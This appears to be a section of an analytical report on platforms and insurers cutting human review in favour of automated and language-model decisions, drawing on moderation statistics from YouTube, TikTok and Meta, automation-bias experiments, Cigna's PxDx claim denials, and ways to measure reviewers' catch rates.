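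User reports and view counts direct reviewers to posts that somebody dislikes or that many people see. A hateful post in a small group whose members agree with it may get no reports and few views. This has mattered more on Facebook and Instagram since January 2025, when Meta stopped looking as actively for less serious violations and began relying more on users to report them, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025).

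Meta also raised the scores at which its systems remove posts. This doesn't necessarily increase human review, because a post that scores just below the new threshold may stay up instead of going to a moderator. In many policy areas, Meta took action on fewer posts after the change.

### When YouTube's reviewers went home

In March 2020, YouTube sent many of its reviewers home because of the pandemic, and most of them couldn't do the work there. Without enough people to check posts with middling scores, YouTube could either leave more of them up or let software take more of them down.

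YouTube chose to remove more videos, especially in child safety and violent extremism, where it accepted more mistaken removals in order to miss fewer violations. Removals in those two areas more than tripled. To limit the harm to creators, YouTube generally didn't issue strikes, which can lead to the loss of a channel, for videos that no person had reviewed.

| YouTube, 2020 | January to March | April to June |
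| --- | --- | --- |
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos restored after appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 49% |

According to YouTube, uploaders appealed slightly under 3% of removals in both quarters, but the share of appeals that succeeded doubled. Reviewers had evidently been preventing many wrong removals. When YouTube stopped having them check videos before removal, some of these errors were instead corrected through appeals, which people still had to judge.

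The 161,000 restored videos are a minimum for the number of mistakes. Uploaders who received no strike had less reason to appeal, and some may not have cared, since more than half of the removed videos had never been viewed. But this doesn't mean that half of all removals were mistakes, because people appeal more often when they think they have a good case.

Facebook was also short of reviewers in the same months, and it acted on less suicide and self-harm content because it relied on people to find and judge it. A shortage of reviewers can therefore lead to too many removals or too few, depending on what the platform does with the posts they would have checked.

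In September 2020, YouTube's chief product officer, Neal Mohan, told the *Financial Times* that the company was bringing back more human reviewers because the machines were less precise. Removals fell to 7.9 million in the third quarter, still well above the level at the start of the year. YouTube could make this change within six months partly because it still had reviewers to bring back. A platform that has ended its contracts with moderation firms would have to hire and train people first.

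### TikTok's automated share in the EU

TikTok's DSA reports give the longest series for one platform, with a break in the middle.

| Period | Removals | Removed automatically | Other removals per month | EU moderators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2023 | 4.0 million | 45% | 2.2 million | 6,125 |
| October to December 2023 | 12.8 million | 49% | 2.2 million | 6,287 |
| July to December 2025 | 112 million | 93.8% | 1.2 million | 3,674 |
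| January to June 2026 | 104 million | 94.1% | 1.0 million | 3,738 |

The first two rows come from TikTok's 2023 report and its report for the following quarter, and count only videos and livestreams removed under its Community Guidelines. The 2025 row is from Mobile Marketing Reads. For 2026, the number of removals is from Social Media Today and the number of moderators is from Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026). The 2025 headcount is the 2026 headcount minus the 64 moderators TikTok added between the two years.

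The automated share may not have doubled. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) reports 27.8 million removals for the first half of 2025. The total rose to 112 million in the second half, when TikTok included comments for the first time. If the entire increase consisted of comments that software removed alone, the 6.9 million removals that weren't automatic would all be among the other 27.8 million, and only 75% of those would be automated. The real figure is probably higher, because people must have removed some of the comments, but the published total doesn't show how much higher.

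The number of removals outside the automated count is more informative, and it fell by about half between late 2023 and early 2026, even though the later figures include comments, advertisements and shop listings as well as videos. Moderators are therefore checking fewer posts, unless they now find violations in a much smaller share of the posts they check.

TikTok also relied on people more for some decisions than for others. In the last quarter of 2023, software alone removed 68% of posts that broke the rules on mental and behavioural health, but only 38% of those in the category that includes hate speech and harassment. Software made 33% of advertisement removals and 19% of account bans on its own. Banning someone has a larger effect than removing one video, so it makes sense to review bans more often.

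None of these shares covers the 60.7 million items that TikTok restricted in the same quarter, for instance by keeping them out of its main recommendation feed. TikTok restricted almost five times as many items as it removed, and it did not report what share of the restrictions was automated.

### Detected or removed?

TikTok's worldwide figures count only videos, so the problem with comments doesn't affect them. The Daily Mirror reports that 144.4 million of the 178.8 million videos removed in the second quarter of 2024, or 81%, were "detected and taken down" by automated technology. The wording leaves it somewhat unclear whether "automated" refers to finding a video or to removing it.

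This figure almost certainly counts removals by software, not detections. Media Update describes the same 144 million videos as "taken down through automation" and separately reports a proactive detection rate of 98.2%. If the 144 million included every video that software found and a person then removed, its share of all removals would probably be much closer to 98.2%. TikTok also describes automatic removal and referral to a moderator as alternatives.

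On that reading, the automated share of removed videos rose from 81% in the second quarter of 2024 to 87% in the last quarter of 2025 and 97% in the first quarter of 2026. The number removed in other ways fell from 34.4 million to 22.7 million over the first 18 months, then to 6 million one quarter later.

In October 2024, TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2024) reported that automation removed 80% of violating videos, up from 62% a year earlier. The announcement was about the EU, but the percentages are probably global. The 80% matches the worldwide figure for spring 2024, while TikTok's EU reports for late 2023 put the share at 45% and 49%, well below 62%.

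### Fewer moderators, and different ones

The number of TikTok moderators in the EU fell by 41%, from 6,354 to 3,738. The first figure is a count from the end of June 2024, according to Social Media Today, though news reports usually date it to October, when TikTok published it. By the end of that December, the number had fallen to 5,807. TikTok added 64 moderators in the first half of 2026, a rise of less than 2%.

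The decline in TikTok's moderators may have begun before the total showed it. Some moderators aren't assigned to a language and review things such as photos and profiles. Their number rose from 413 at the end of 2023 to 1,508 in mid-2024, according to Euronews (2024). Over the same six months, the number assigned to a language fell by 17%, from 5,874 to 4,846, while the published total rose slightly. German-language moderators fell from 837 to 597. TikTok may have moved some people between categories without changing their work, but moderators who don't read German can't judge whether a German post is insulting.

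Over the same two years, TikTok's EU audience grew from about 150 million to 189 million users. TikTok had one moderator for about every 24,000 users in 2024 and now has one for every 51,000. The DSA doesn't forbid this. In January 2025, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the law sets no specific rules on moderation resources and allows automated moderation (*Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission*, 2025).

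### How TikTok measures its mistakes

TikTok reported an error rate of about 6% for its automated moderation in September 2023 and 1.4% for the following quarter. At least part of that drop probably came from a change in measurement, because the systems had only a few weeks to improve. The first figure measured errors among removals. The second also included restrictions, which are far more numerous, and counted an error whenever TikTok overturned a decision.

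A rough calculation from the appeal figures supports this explanation. In September, TikTok restored 267,140 items after appeals, equal to about 7% of that month's removals. In the next quarter it restored 945,095, which is again about 7% of removals but only 1.3% of removals and restrictions together. (These counts include decisions that people made, and some appeals concern an earlier period, so the percentages are approximate.)

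TikTok received 1,588,819 appeals from uploaders and advertisers in that quarter, so roughly six in ten succeeded. The accuracy rate can still be 98.6% because all unchallenged decisions are counted as correct. As with YouTube, appealed decisions are not a random sample, and the true error rate is somewhere between 1.4% and roughly 60%.

The later rates don't show steady progress either. In another *Digital Services Act* post (2025), TikTok put the accuracy of automated moderation at 99.1% for the second half of 2024. It reported 99.2% for the first half of 2025. For the second half of 2025, when it began counting comments, it reported that 97.6% of automated decisions were "confirmed as correct", according to Social Media Today. If the definition stayed the same, the error rate tripled, from 0.8% to 2.4%. At the higher rate, about 2.5 million of the 105 million automated decisions would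 have been wrong. Software may be worse at judging comments, which are short and often make sense only as replies.

### Language models in the review queue

An older classifier learns a rule from thousands of labelled examples and returns a score. It might detect the slur on the teacher's poster but not that she is quoting it. A large language model can read the written rule with the transcript and caption, and assess whether the rule applies. It can therefore decide many of the cases that platforms used to send to people because the classifier's score was inconclusive.

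By May 2025, Meta had begun to reduce human review by using language models to take posts out of its review queues when the models were highly confident that the posts broke no rules. Suppose classifiers send 1,000 posts to the queue and 200 of them break the rules. If a language model clears 600 and is wrong about 12 of those, moderators get 400 posts, of which 188 break the rules. Nearly half of the posts they review are now violations, up from a fifth, so they spend less of their time on posts that break no rules. But the 12 violations the model cleared stay up, and Meta will learn of them only if users report them or staff check a sample of cleared posts.

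TikTok has used the models partly to prepare cases for people. For example, a model can extract the factual claims from a long video so that a moderator can check each claim instead of watching the whole video. The moderator still makes the decision but depends on the model's list of claims. If the list leaves out the only false claim, the moderator may approve the video.

### Meta replaces reviewers

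In December 2025, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) described a move to newer models over "the next few years", with less human review in areas that software could easily handle. Three months later, Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) made the plan more definite, promising to switch to "AI-first enforcement" wherever the models consistently did better than existing methods in tests. On the same day, Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that Meta would soon cut back on the outside firms that employ many of its moderators.

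Meta said people would still write the rules, train and test the models, and make the most complex decisions. Its examples of such decisions were final decisions on appeals against disabled accounts and legally required reports to the police. Of these tasks, only the decisions count as human review.

By June 2026, language models had replaced about half of all human review requests at Meta, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which summarises a *Financial Times* report. Meta aimed to raise that share to around 90% for certain types of content by the end of the year.

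Accounts of that report disagree on when Meta reached 50%. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* says it happened in 2025. Social Media Today (2026) wrote in late June that AI tools were handling half of these tasks "now", and heise online also treats the figure as current. The later date fits Meta's own documents better, since in March 2026 the company still said it was experimenting with the more advanced systems. Some of the replacement must have happened in 2025, though, because language models were already clearing queues by then.

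The 50% is a share of review requests, which are cases that would otherwise have gone to a person, not of all posts or removals. The 90% target covers only some types of content, according to heise online and The Decoder, although Social Media Today concluded that AI would soon make virtually all content decisions. If the number of requests stayed the same, going from 50% to 90% for one type of content would cut its human reviews by four-fifths.

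### Thirteen per cent fewer mistakes

Meta's main evidence is its statement to the *Guardian* that its new systems make on average 13% fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing its rules, and find 10% more real violations (quoted in Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*).

The statement gives neither error rate, but if reviewers got 100 of every 1,000 removals wrong, software with a 13% lower error rate would get 87 wrong. That is a useful but modest improvement. A lower rate also doesn't guarantee fewer mistakes in total, because software can judge many more posts than people could. At those rates, reviewers who removed a million posts would make 100,000 mistakes, and software that removed two million would make 174,000.

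An average can also hide large differences. In its March announcement, Meta reported that AI caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as people did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. If a few areas improved that much but the average is 13%, others must have improved much less, and some may have got worse. A better average doesn't help someone who posts in a language the models handle badly.

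Aswad, Carozza and two colleagues chair the Oversight Board, a body Meta created to review its moderation decisions. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, they welcomed the plan's potential to reduce wrongful removals and spare moderators from disturbing material, but urged Meta to publish its test results and show how the models perform across cultures and in conflict zones.

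Meta does publish one relevant measure, the share of its removals that were correct. In the third quarter of 2025 this was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. By the end of June 2026 it was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). So wrong removals didn't become more common as language models took over reviewers' work, and on Instagram they probably became less common. However, the figures also include the many removals that older software made in both periods.

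It is harder to tell whether Meta now misses more. Meta estimates how often people see violating content by checking a sample of views. On Facebook, the estimate for nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% of views in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, and Meta credits language models with closing gaps in enforcement. But Meta had announced in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it would start using AI to help measure these rates too. If the model that checks the sample misses the same violations as the model that moderates the posts, those violations will not appear in the estimate.

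### What employees describe

In November 2026, Meta employees told the *Guardian* that the change had been "a mess". They said the AI systems often miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should stay up. They also said mistakes had become harder to correct. One described having trouble finding a colleague who could help with a difficult case, and another had tried to contact teams that no longer existed. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes the newspaper as reporting that Meta had cut some teams by half or two-thirds.

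Meta rejects the criticism and points to its tests and to users' right to appeal. Both accounts could be accurate. Employees who handle complaints see the cases that went wrong, but can't tell from them how common mistakes are. Meta's tests may measure average performance well and still miss a failure in one language or during one election.

The employees' complaint about corrections is the more worrying one, because Meta's figures don't cover it. A platform can make fewer mistakes and still leave its users worse off if each mistake takes much longer to correct. Fast correction also matters when software fails suddenly, as in late 2025, when a bug briefly more than doubled the number of posts Meta removed by mistake.

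Cutting reviewers may also weaken the models later. Meta trained the models partly on its reviewers' decisions on appeals, according to heise online. Slang and political symbols keep changing, so the models will need new examples, and fewer people will be producing them.

### Comparing platforms in the EU database

The EU's public database of moderation decisions should show which platforms still rely on people. In *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2024), Drolsbach and Pröllochs analysed 156 million decisions from two of its first months. Most were automated. X reported using no automation, but TikTok made more than 350 times as many decisions per user. A platform that restricts as little as X could, in principle, have people review nearly all of its restrictions, so a high share of human review would show only that it restricts very little.

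X's figures were doubtful from the beginning. In *The DSA's Transparency Database* (2025), Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci checked 353 million decisions from the database's first 100 days against the platforms' own reports, and X had the most inconsistencies of the eight platforms they studied. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci found that two years later X was still marking nearly all its decisions as non-automated, so unfamiliarity with a new form is unlikely to explain the problem.

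Papaevangelou and Votta studied an even larger sample, 439 million decisions by eight platforms, but sample size can't correct for companies applying the labels differently. Meta, which marks no Facebook or Instagram decisions as fully automated, may use "partially automated" for any process that people designed or supervise, even when nobody looks at the post. If so, ranking platforms by fully automated decisions would put Facebook level with a platform where moderators read every post.

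Meta first used its language models to clear posts from the review queue. More accurate labels still wouldn't capture this, because the database records restrictions and clearing a post doesn't restrict it. Meta could therefore stop sending millions of suspicious posts to human reviewers without changing any entry in the database.

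## When reviewers stop catching errors

An organisation can review exactly as many cases as before and correct far fewer mistakes. Suppose people review 100,000 cases in which the system has made 1,000 errors. If their catch rate is 80%, they correct 800 errors and leave 200. If it drops to 40%, they correct 400 and leave 600. The review share hasn't changed, but three times as many wrong decisions take effect. (Under the cost rule, a lower catch rate also makes fewer cases worth reviewing.)

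### Accepting the machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) measured it by having 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

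| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures come from *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of the research. The last column is in effect the share of wrong suggestions that the radiologists corrected, and even the very experienced ones corrected fewer than half.

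The difference between the columns overstates the harm because it compares wrong advice with right advice. Without any advice, the radiologists might still have misread some of those mammograms. Choosing the wrong category is also not always as serious as missing a cancer. A real product that was wrong on 30% of scans would probably lose its users' trust, so the results don't show how often radiologists would follow a more accurate one.

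Another experiment, with 223 healthcare professionals, did compare wrong advice with none. Participants were less accurate with wrong advice than with no advice, though right advice helped them a great deal. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, which describes the experiment, adds that people defer to software more when its answer is harder to check. A reviewer may well confirm an applicant's income if that takes opening one payslip, but accepting the software's suggestion is more tempting when checking it means reading a 60-page file.

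Software can also affect where people look. In a newer study in *Radiology*, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the software gave a false all-clear, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Eye tracking showed that the readers examined those scans less closely. Some may therefore have missed the cancer because they never looked at it properly, rather than because they saw it and deferred to the software.

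Wrong suggestions can cause false alarms too. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without software, which sometimes marked harmless features as aneurysms (bulges in an artery). Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the scans with these false marks as unremarkable without the software, but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable with or without it. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings, and the very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment were often misled, so experience is not a dependable protection.

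### When errors are rare

People also miss things because they rarely see them. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues had people search images for a target and varied how often it appeared. When the target was in half of the images, people missed it 7% of the time. When it was in 1% of them, they missed it 30% of the time, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Researchers have since found the same effect in trained radiologists and airport security staff.

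Reviewers look for the system's errors, so a more accurate system can make them less reliable by making those errors rarer. In the example of 100,000 cases, errors are already as rare as Wolfe's rarest targets, and in practice they can be much rarer. In the German screening study, radiologists found cancer in only about one in 5,800 scans the software had tagged as normal.

One explanation is that people give up searching sooner when they don't expect to find anything. Another is that their attention drifts. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked how often 60 people's minds wandered while they searched for rare or common targets. They concluded, in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, that mind wandering was the main cause of missed rare targets. Both explanations could be true.

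Most of these experiments used simple images, so the numbers may not carry over to someone checking loan files. Even radiology experiments can make the task easier than it is in a clinic. For example, in Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, half of the mammograms came from women with cancer. A catch rate measured on such a set may overstate the rate in routine screening, where nearly every scan is normal.

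When a language model clears harmless posts from the review queue, as at Meta, moderators come across violations more often and may miss fewer of them.

### Too little time

The evidence on time pressure is less precise. The EDPS cites a 2017 paper by Cummings on decision support, mainly in aviation, which argues that people under time pressure are less likely to look for information that contradicts the computer. The claim is plausible, but it doesn't establish what share of errors reviewers catch with, say, 30 seconds per case compared with five minutes.

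More time isn't always enough, either. People still missed rare targets when Wolfe's team made them wait before answering. A reviewer needs enough time to open the file and read it, but their attention may wander during any extra time.

*A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes an error that takes careful reading to find. Debby Day reviewed treatment requests at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. In one file, for a newborn who needed an epilepsy evaluation, a nurse had listed the mother as the patient. The mistake would almost certainly have led to a refusal, but Day corrected it. She said her bosses warned her in 2020 that she might lose her job if she didn't work faster.

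### Cigna's bulk denials

Cigna also had a much faster review of bills for tests and treatments that patients had already received. Its PxDx process ("procedure to diagnosis") compares the code for the procedure with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers it necessary. If they match, Cigna pays automatically. If they don't, the claim goes to a medical director, one of the company's doctors, who can approve the denial.

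In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 health insurance claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Former employees said the doctors signed off on denials in batches without seeing patient records. "We literally click and submit," one of them told the reporters. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the two months, which would have taken about a year of full-time work at one minute each.

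Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, was one of the patients. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no previous deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid.

Few patients appeal, and Cigna itself estimated that only 5% would. Before 2014 the company had paid every claim for a certain nerve test without looking at the file. It calculated that adding the test to PxDx would produce 17,800 more denials and save about $2.4 million a year, or roughly $135 per denial.

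Cigna responded that the report was full of errors. It said PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost procedures and uses simple code matching, not artificial intelligence, and that 94% of the claims it checks are paid automatically. Patients have already had their care, and their doctors can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code. Cigna also denied that its medical directors had any incentive to refuse claims.

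The 94% is consistent with the reported number of denials. If the other 6% produced 300,000 denials in two months, PxDx would have checked about 5 million claims. The dispute is over what the doctors did with that 6%. In a court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said that its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

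Even by Cigna's account, the doctors were largely repeating a comparison the software had already made. They could catch a faulty match, but not a case like van Terheyden's, where the reason to pay was in his medical record. If ProPublica's account is right, the review was nominal, even though the records showed that doctors had reviewed 100% of the denials.

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd dismissed their claim for unpaid benefits but let them pursue parts of their claims that Cigna had breached its duty to plan members and violated California's unfair competition law. He relied on Cigna's own requirement that a doctor evaluate whether care was needed, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). Three of the six plaintiffs could not pursue the remaining claims because Cigna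 provided evidence that their bills never went through PxDx and they offered none to the contrary, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025).

Another plaintiff left the case in August 2026, leaving two. Both sides then proposed arguing from October 2026 to March 2027 over whether it can proceed as a class action, according to their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The court had earlier scheduled a trial for November 2027, and a similar case is under way in Connecticut. How long the doctors spent on each claim and whether the process was lawful therefore remain unresolved in the California case.

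### How a falling override rate misleads managers

When reviewers accept more of the system's decisions, the override rate falls, which looks to a manager just like an improvement in the system. The manager may then give each reviewer more cases, leaving less time for each case. Reviewers then catch even fewer errors, and the override rate falls again.

Here is how that could happen over three years, with invented numbers for every 100,000 cases reviewed.

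| Year | What changed | System's errors | Catch rate | Override rate | Errors left uncorrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Nothing yet | 2,000 | 80% | 1.6% | 400 |
| 2 | The system improves, so errors become rarer | 1,000 | 60% | 0.6% | 400 |
| 3 | Managers give reviewers more cases | 1,000 | 30% | 0.3% | 700 |

The system made half as many errors in year 3 as in year 1, and the override rate fell by four-fifths, but uncorrected errors rose from 400 to 700. A manager who ended review at that point would be partly right, because reviewers were now correcting only 300 errors, but would be wrong to conclude that the system made only 300. It made 1,000, and at the original catch rate reviewers would have corrected 800 of them.

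The experiments support the first step of this loop, in which reviewers catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer or as they come to trust the system. It is harder to know how often managers draw the wrong conclusion, because organisations rarely publish their reasons for cutting review.

According to the EDPS, an outside audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. A rate that high could result from an accurate system or from officers who rarely questioned it.

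### Test cases with known answers

The organisation can tell these situations apart by planting test cases with deliberately wrong decisions in the queue, without telling reviewers which ones they are, and counting how many the reviewers catch. If all the reviewers' overrides of real decisions are correct, the number of real errors is roughly the number of those overrides divided by the catch rate.

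Suppose two teams each review 100,000 cases and override 400. Their managers plant 200 wrong decisions in each queue.

| | Team A | Team B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real cases overridden | 400 | 400 |
| Planted errors caught | 160 of 200 | 20 of 200 |
| Estimated catch rate | 80% | 10% |
| Estimated real errors | 500 | 4,000 |
| Real errors left uncorrected | 100 | 3,600 |

Chance can't explain a difference this large. With 200 test cases, Team A's true catch rate is probably between 74% and 85%, and Team B's between 6% and 15%. But if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, both estimates will be too high. The organisation must also make sure that a planted decision never takes effect.

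Airports already test whether baggage screeners are catching threats. Many countries require Threat Image Projection, which adds a fake gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a real bag. Screeners find out immediately whether they spotted it. In the US, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to take more training.

Planted cases may also improve performance, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026). In the first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls. Each student saw 250 ordinary images, only 10% of which contained a T. In another round, the researchers added 50 test images and told the students after each one whether it had contained a T. Some students saw the test images in a block, with a T in half of them, while the others saw them spread through the round, with a T in every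 one.

Both methods helped the students find more of the Ts in the ordinary images, with hardly any more false alarms. The students also took longer to decide that no T was there, about 3.0 seconds instead of 2.8, which suggests they searched more thoroughly. In earlier work by Wolfe's team, bursts of common targets had also helped but had raised false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

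The gain was narrow, though, and came less from feedback than from seeing the target more often. When students had to look for both a T and an O, planted Ts mainly helped them find Ts. So an insurer that plants only forged receipts may get better at catching forged receipts but no better at catching wrongful refusals of honest customers. It would also overestimate how often its reviewers catch other errors, and planted cases would help it least with errors that nobody has thought of.

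Test cases also take up reviewers' time. Becker and colleagues added one test image for every five ordinary ones. At that rate, the online shop with 20,000 orders in its monthly queue would spend another $16,000 a month, at $4 per review. Measuring the catch rate with 200 test cases would cost only $800.

### Which designs help

Reviewers can record their own answer before they see the machine's. The EDPS recommends this for decisions that aren't urgent, and says that some clinics already encourage it. It should help guard against automation bias, because reviewers can't copy an answer they haven't seen. The "safety net" alerts in the German screening study also came after the radiologist's own judgement. They are good evidence that software can catch a person's mistakes, but they don't show how well people catch the software's. Judging first also saves little labour, because reviewers still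 have to do the whole job on every case.

Marking doubtful cases can direct reviewers' attention to where it is most useful. In Sweden's MASAI trial, only the riskiest tenth of scans went to two radiologists. The trial supports marking doubtful cases and reducing workload together, but it can't show how much each contributes. Other evidence for limiting workloads, such as Zhang and colleagues' work on tired reviewers, relies on simulated people.

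But reviewers may pay less attention to a case marked as safe, or not marked at all. This may partly explain why the German radiologists spent less time on scans tagged as normal. If the software is confident and wrong, its marks will direct reviewers away from the error. Too many marks are also a burden. In the *Radiology* study, cases with four or more marks took 34 seconds to read, compared with 25 for those with none.

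Explaining a system's recommendations doesn't reliably help reviewers catch errors. In a 2021 experiment described by the EDPS, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients, and their accuracy fell when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. Other researchers found that explanations can reduce overreliance, particularly when the task is hard and the explanation is simple. Explanations probably help when they make an answer easier to check. A reviewer told "refused because the income is below £20,000" can look up the income, but one told "refused because of the overall risk profile" has nothing specific to check.

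Several attempts to make people search more thoroughly have failed to stop them missing rare targets. Becker and colleagues list two, using eye-tracking software to show people where they hadn't looked and splitting images in half. Filming people improved their searches in general, but rare targets were still harder to find than common ones. Rewards may help somewhat. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets better when the rewards for different targets were unequal, although a target's frequency mattered more than its reward.

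Adding a second reviewer has also produced conflicting results. Two people who each catch 40% of errors would together catch 64% if their misses were unrelated. But they may both miss the same difficult cases and trust the same machine.

Training for reviewers can include the system's mistakes. Research cited by the EDPS found that people who saw a system fail during training showed less automation bias afterwards. The mammography experiment instead began with ten correct suggestions in a row. New reviewers at many organisations probably have a similar first week, because most of an accurate system's suggestions are correct.

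Discrimination is especially hard for reviewers to catch. In experiments by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, participants were no more likely to follow a system designed to be fair than one that wasn't. A reviewer who handles one application at a time can't easily see that a system refuses women more often than equally qualified men, because that pattern shows up only when somebody compares many decisions.

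## Costs, staffing and targets that push review down

Managers can easily see what review costs but rarely the losses it prevents. In the earlier online shop example, reviewing 20,000 orders a month costs $80,000 and prevents about $179,000 in losses. Only the $80,000 appears in the fraud team's budget, because losses that never happened aren't in anyone's accounts.

Suppose the shop tells the team to cut its costs by 60%. The obvious way is to stop reviewing the 12,000 orders that each have a 3% chance of error. That meets the target by saving $48,000 a month, but the shop loses $57,600 a month on errors that reviewers would have caught, which leaves it $9,600 a month worse off.

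### Merchants who want to spend less

In the 2026 merchant survey, Visa Acceptance Solutions asked fraud specialists whether their top priority was reducing fraud, improving the customer's experience or keeping operating costs down. The share who chose costs rose from 10% in 2024 to 29% in 2026, about the same as for each of the other two. The change in the 2026 sample is unlikely to explain this rise, because the share had already risen significantly in 2025.

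Staff budgets are tight too. Among senior fraud specialists, 52% expected spending on staff to stay flat or fall over the next two years. Yet 52% of fraud specialists said their work had taken more time over the past year, and only 13% said it had taken less. Even without layoffs, a flat budget reduces the share of orders that staff review if the business grows. If a merchant's orders grow by 20% a year and its staff can review only as many as before, the share reviewed falls from 20% to under 12% in three years.

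Fraud rose from 3.0% to 3.5% of orders between the 2025 and 2026 surveys. Reduced human review may have contributed, but merchants also reported using less fraud software, and the sample had changed.

Merchants may also drop review to improve the customer's experience. Members of the Merchant Risk Council screened 3% of orders by hand in the 2025 survey. In 2026, 51% of members put the customer's experience first and only 13% put costs first, compared with 30% of other large merchants. A manual check holds up the order, so a merchant that wants to give instant answers has a reason to avoid it even if it can afford the reviewers.

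### Instant decisions at Meta

Speed was also a reason for Meta to change how it checks its own products. Staff used to assess whether a new feature could violate users' privacy, harm children or spread misleading content, and Meta could not launch it until they approved. Allyn and Bond (2025) reported from internal documents that the company would soon automate up to 90% of these reviews.

Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project. The team usually gets an "instant decision" that lists the risks and what it must do about them, then itself confirms that it has met the requirements. People still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but no longer by default.

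Meta lets product teams decide whether to ask for a human review, but judges them partly on how quickly they launch, which gives them a reason not to ask. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises" that missed significant risks.

Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions, keeping people for "novel and complex issues" and auditing what the software decided. It told *Fortune* that technology would make these low-risk decisions more consistent and predictable (Burleigh 2025, *Meta wants to replace its human workers with AI*). But the documents show that Meta was considering automation in areas such as AI safety and risks to young people. Many changes in those areas may be trivial, so this doesn't disprove Meta's account, but outsiders can't check which decisions it treats as low-risk. Decisions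 about products and user data in the EU were to stay with Meta's Irish headquarters.

Volume is a weaker reason to automate the review of product changes than to automate content moderation. People could never read billions of posts, but Meta launches far fewer product changes. A single change can affect billions of users, so the possible loss can be large enough to justify a review under the cost rule even when a mistake is unlikely.

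In October 2025 Meta laid off more than 100 people in its risk organisation, according to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*. Better automation meant that "we don't need as many roles", according to an internal memo it quotes. Shibu (2025), in *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*, reports the same explanation from Michel Protti, the executive in charge.

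### A hospital chief's proposal

Radiologists are expensive reviewers, and growing demand for scans is making them more so. On 25 March 2026, Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, told a forum that "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment", provided hospitals take on the regulatory challenge, according to Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace*. Katz suggested autonomous triage for breast scans, in which software could read them first and radiologists could check only the abnormal ones. He expected "major savings" and better access to screening.

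Two other hospital chiefs on the panel were enthusiastic. Sandra Scott, whose small Brooklyn hospital has tight margins, said it would be "a game-changer". David Lubarsky, of the Westchester Medical Center Health Network, said his network's software was better than people. He said that for women not at high risk, a negative result was wrong only about three times in 10,000.

That rate is close to the one in 3,400 from the Norwegian study of low-scoring mammograms, and like that figure, it probably leaves out cancers diagnosed between screening rounds.

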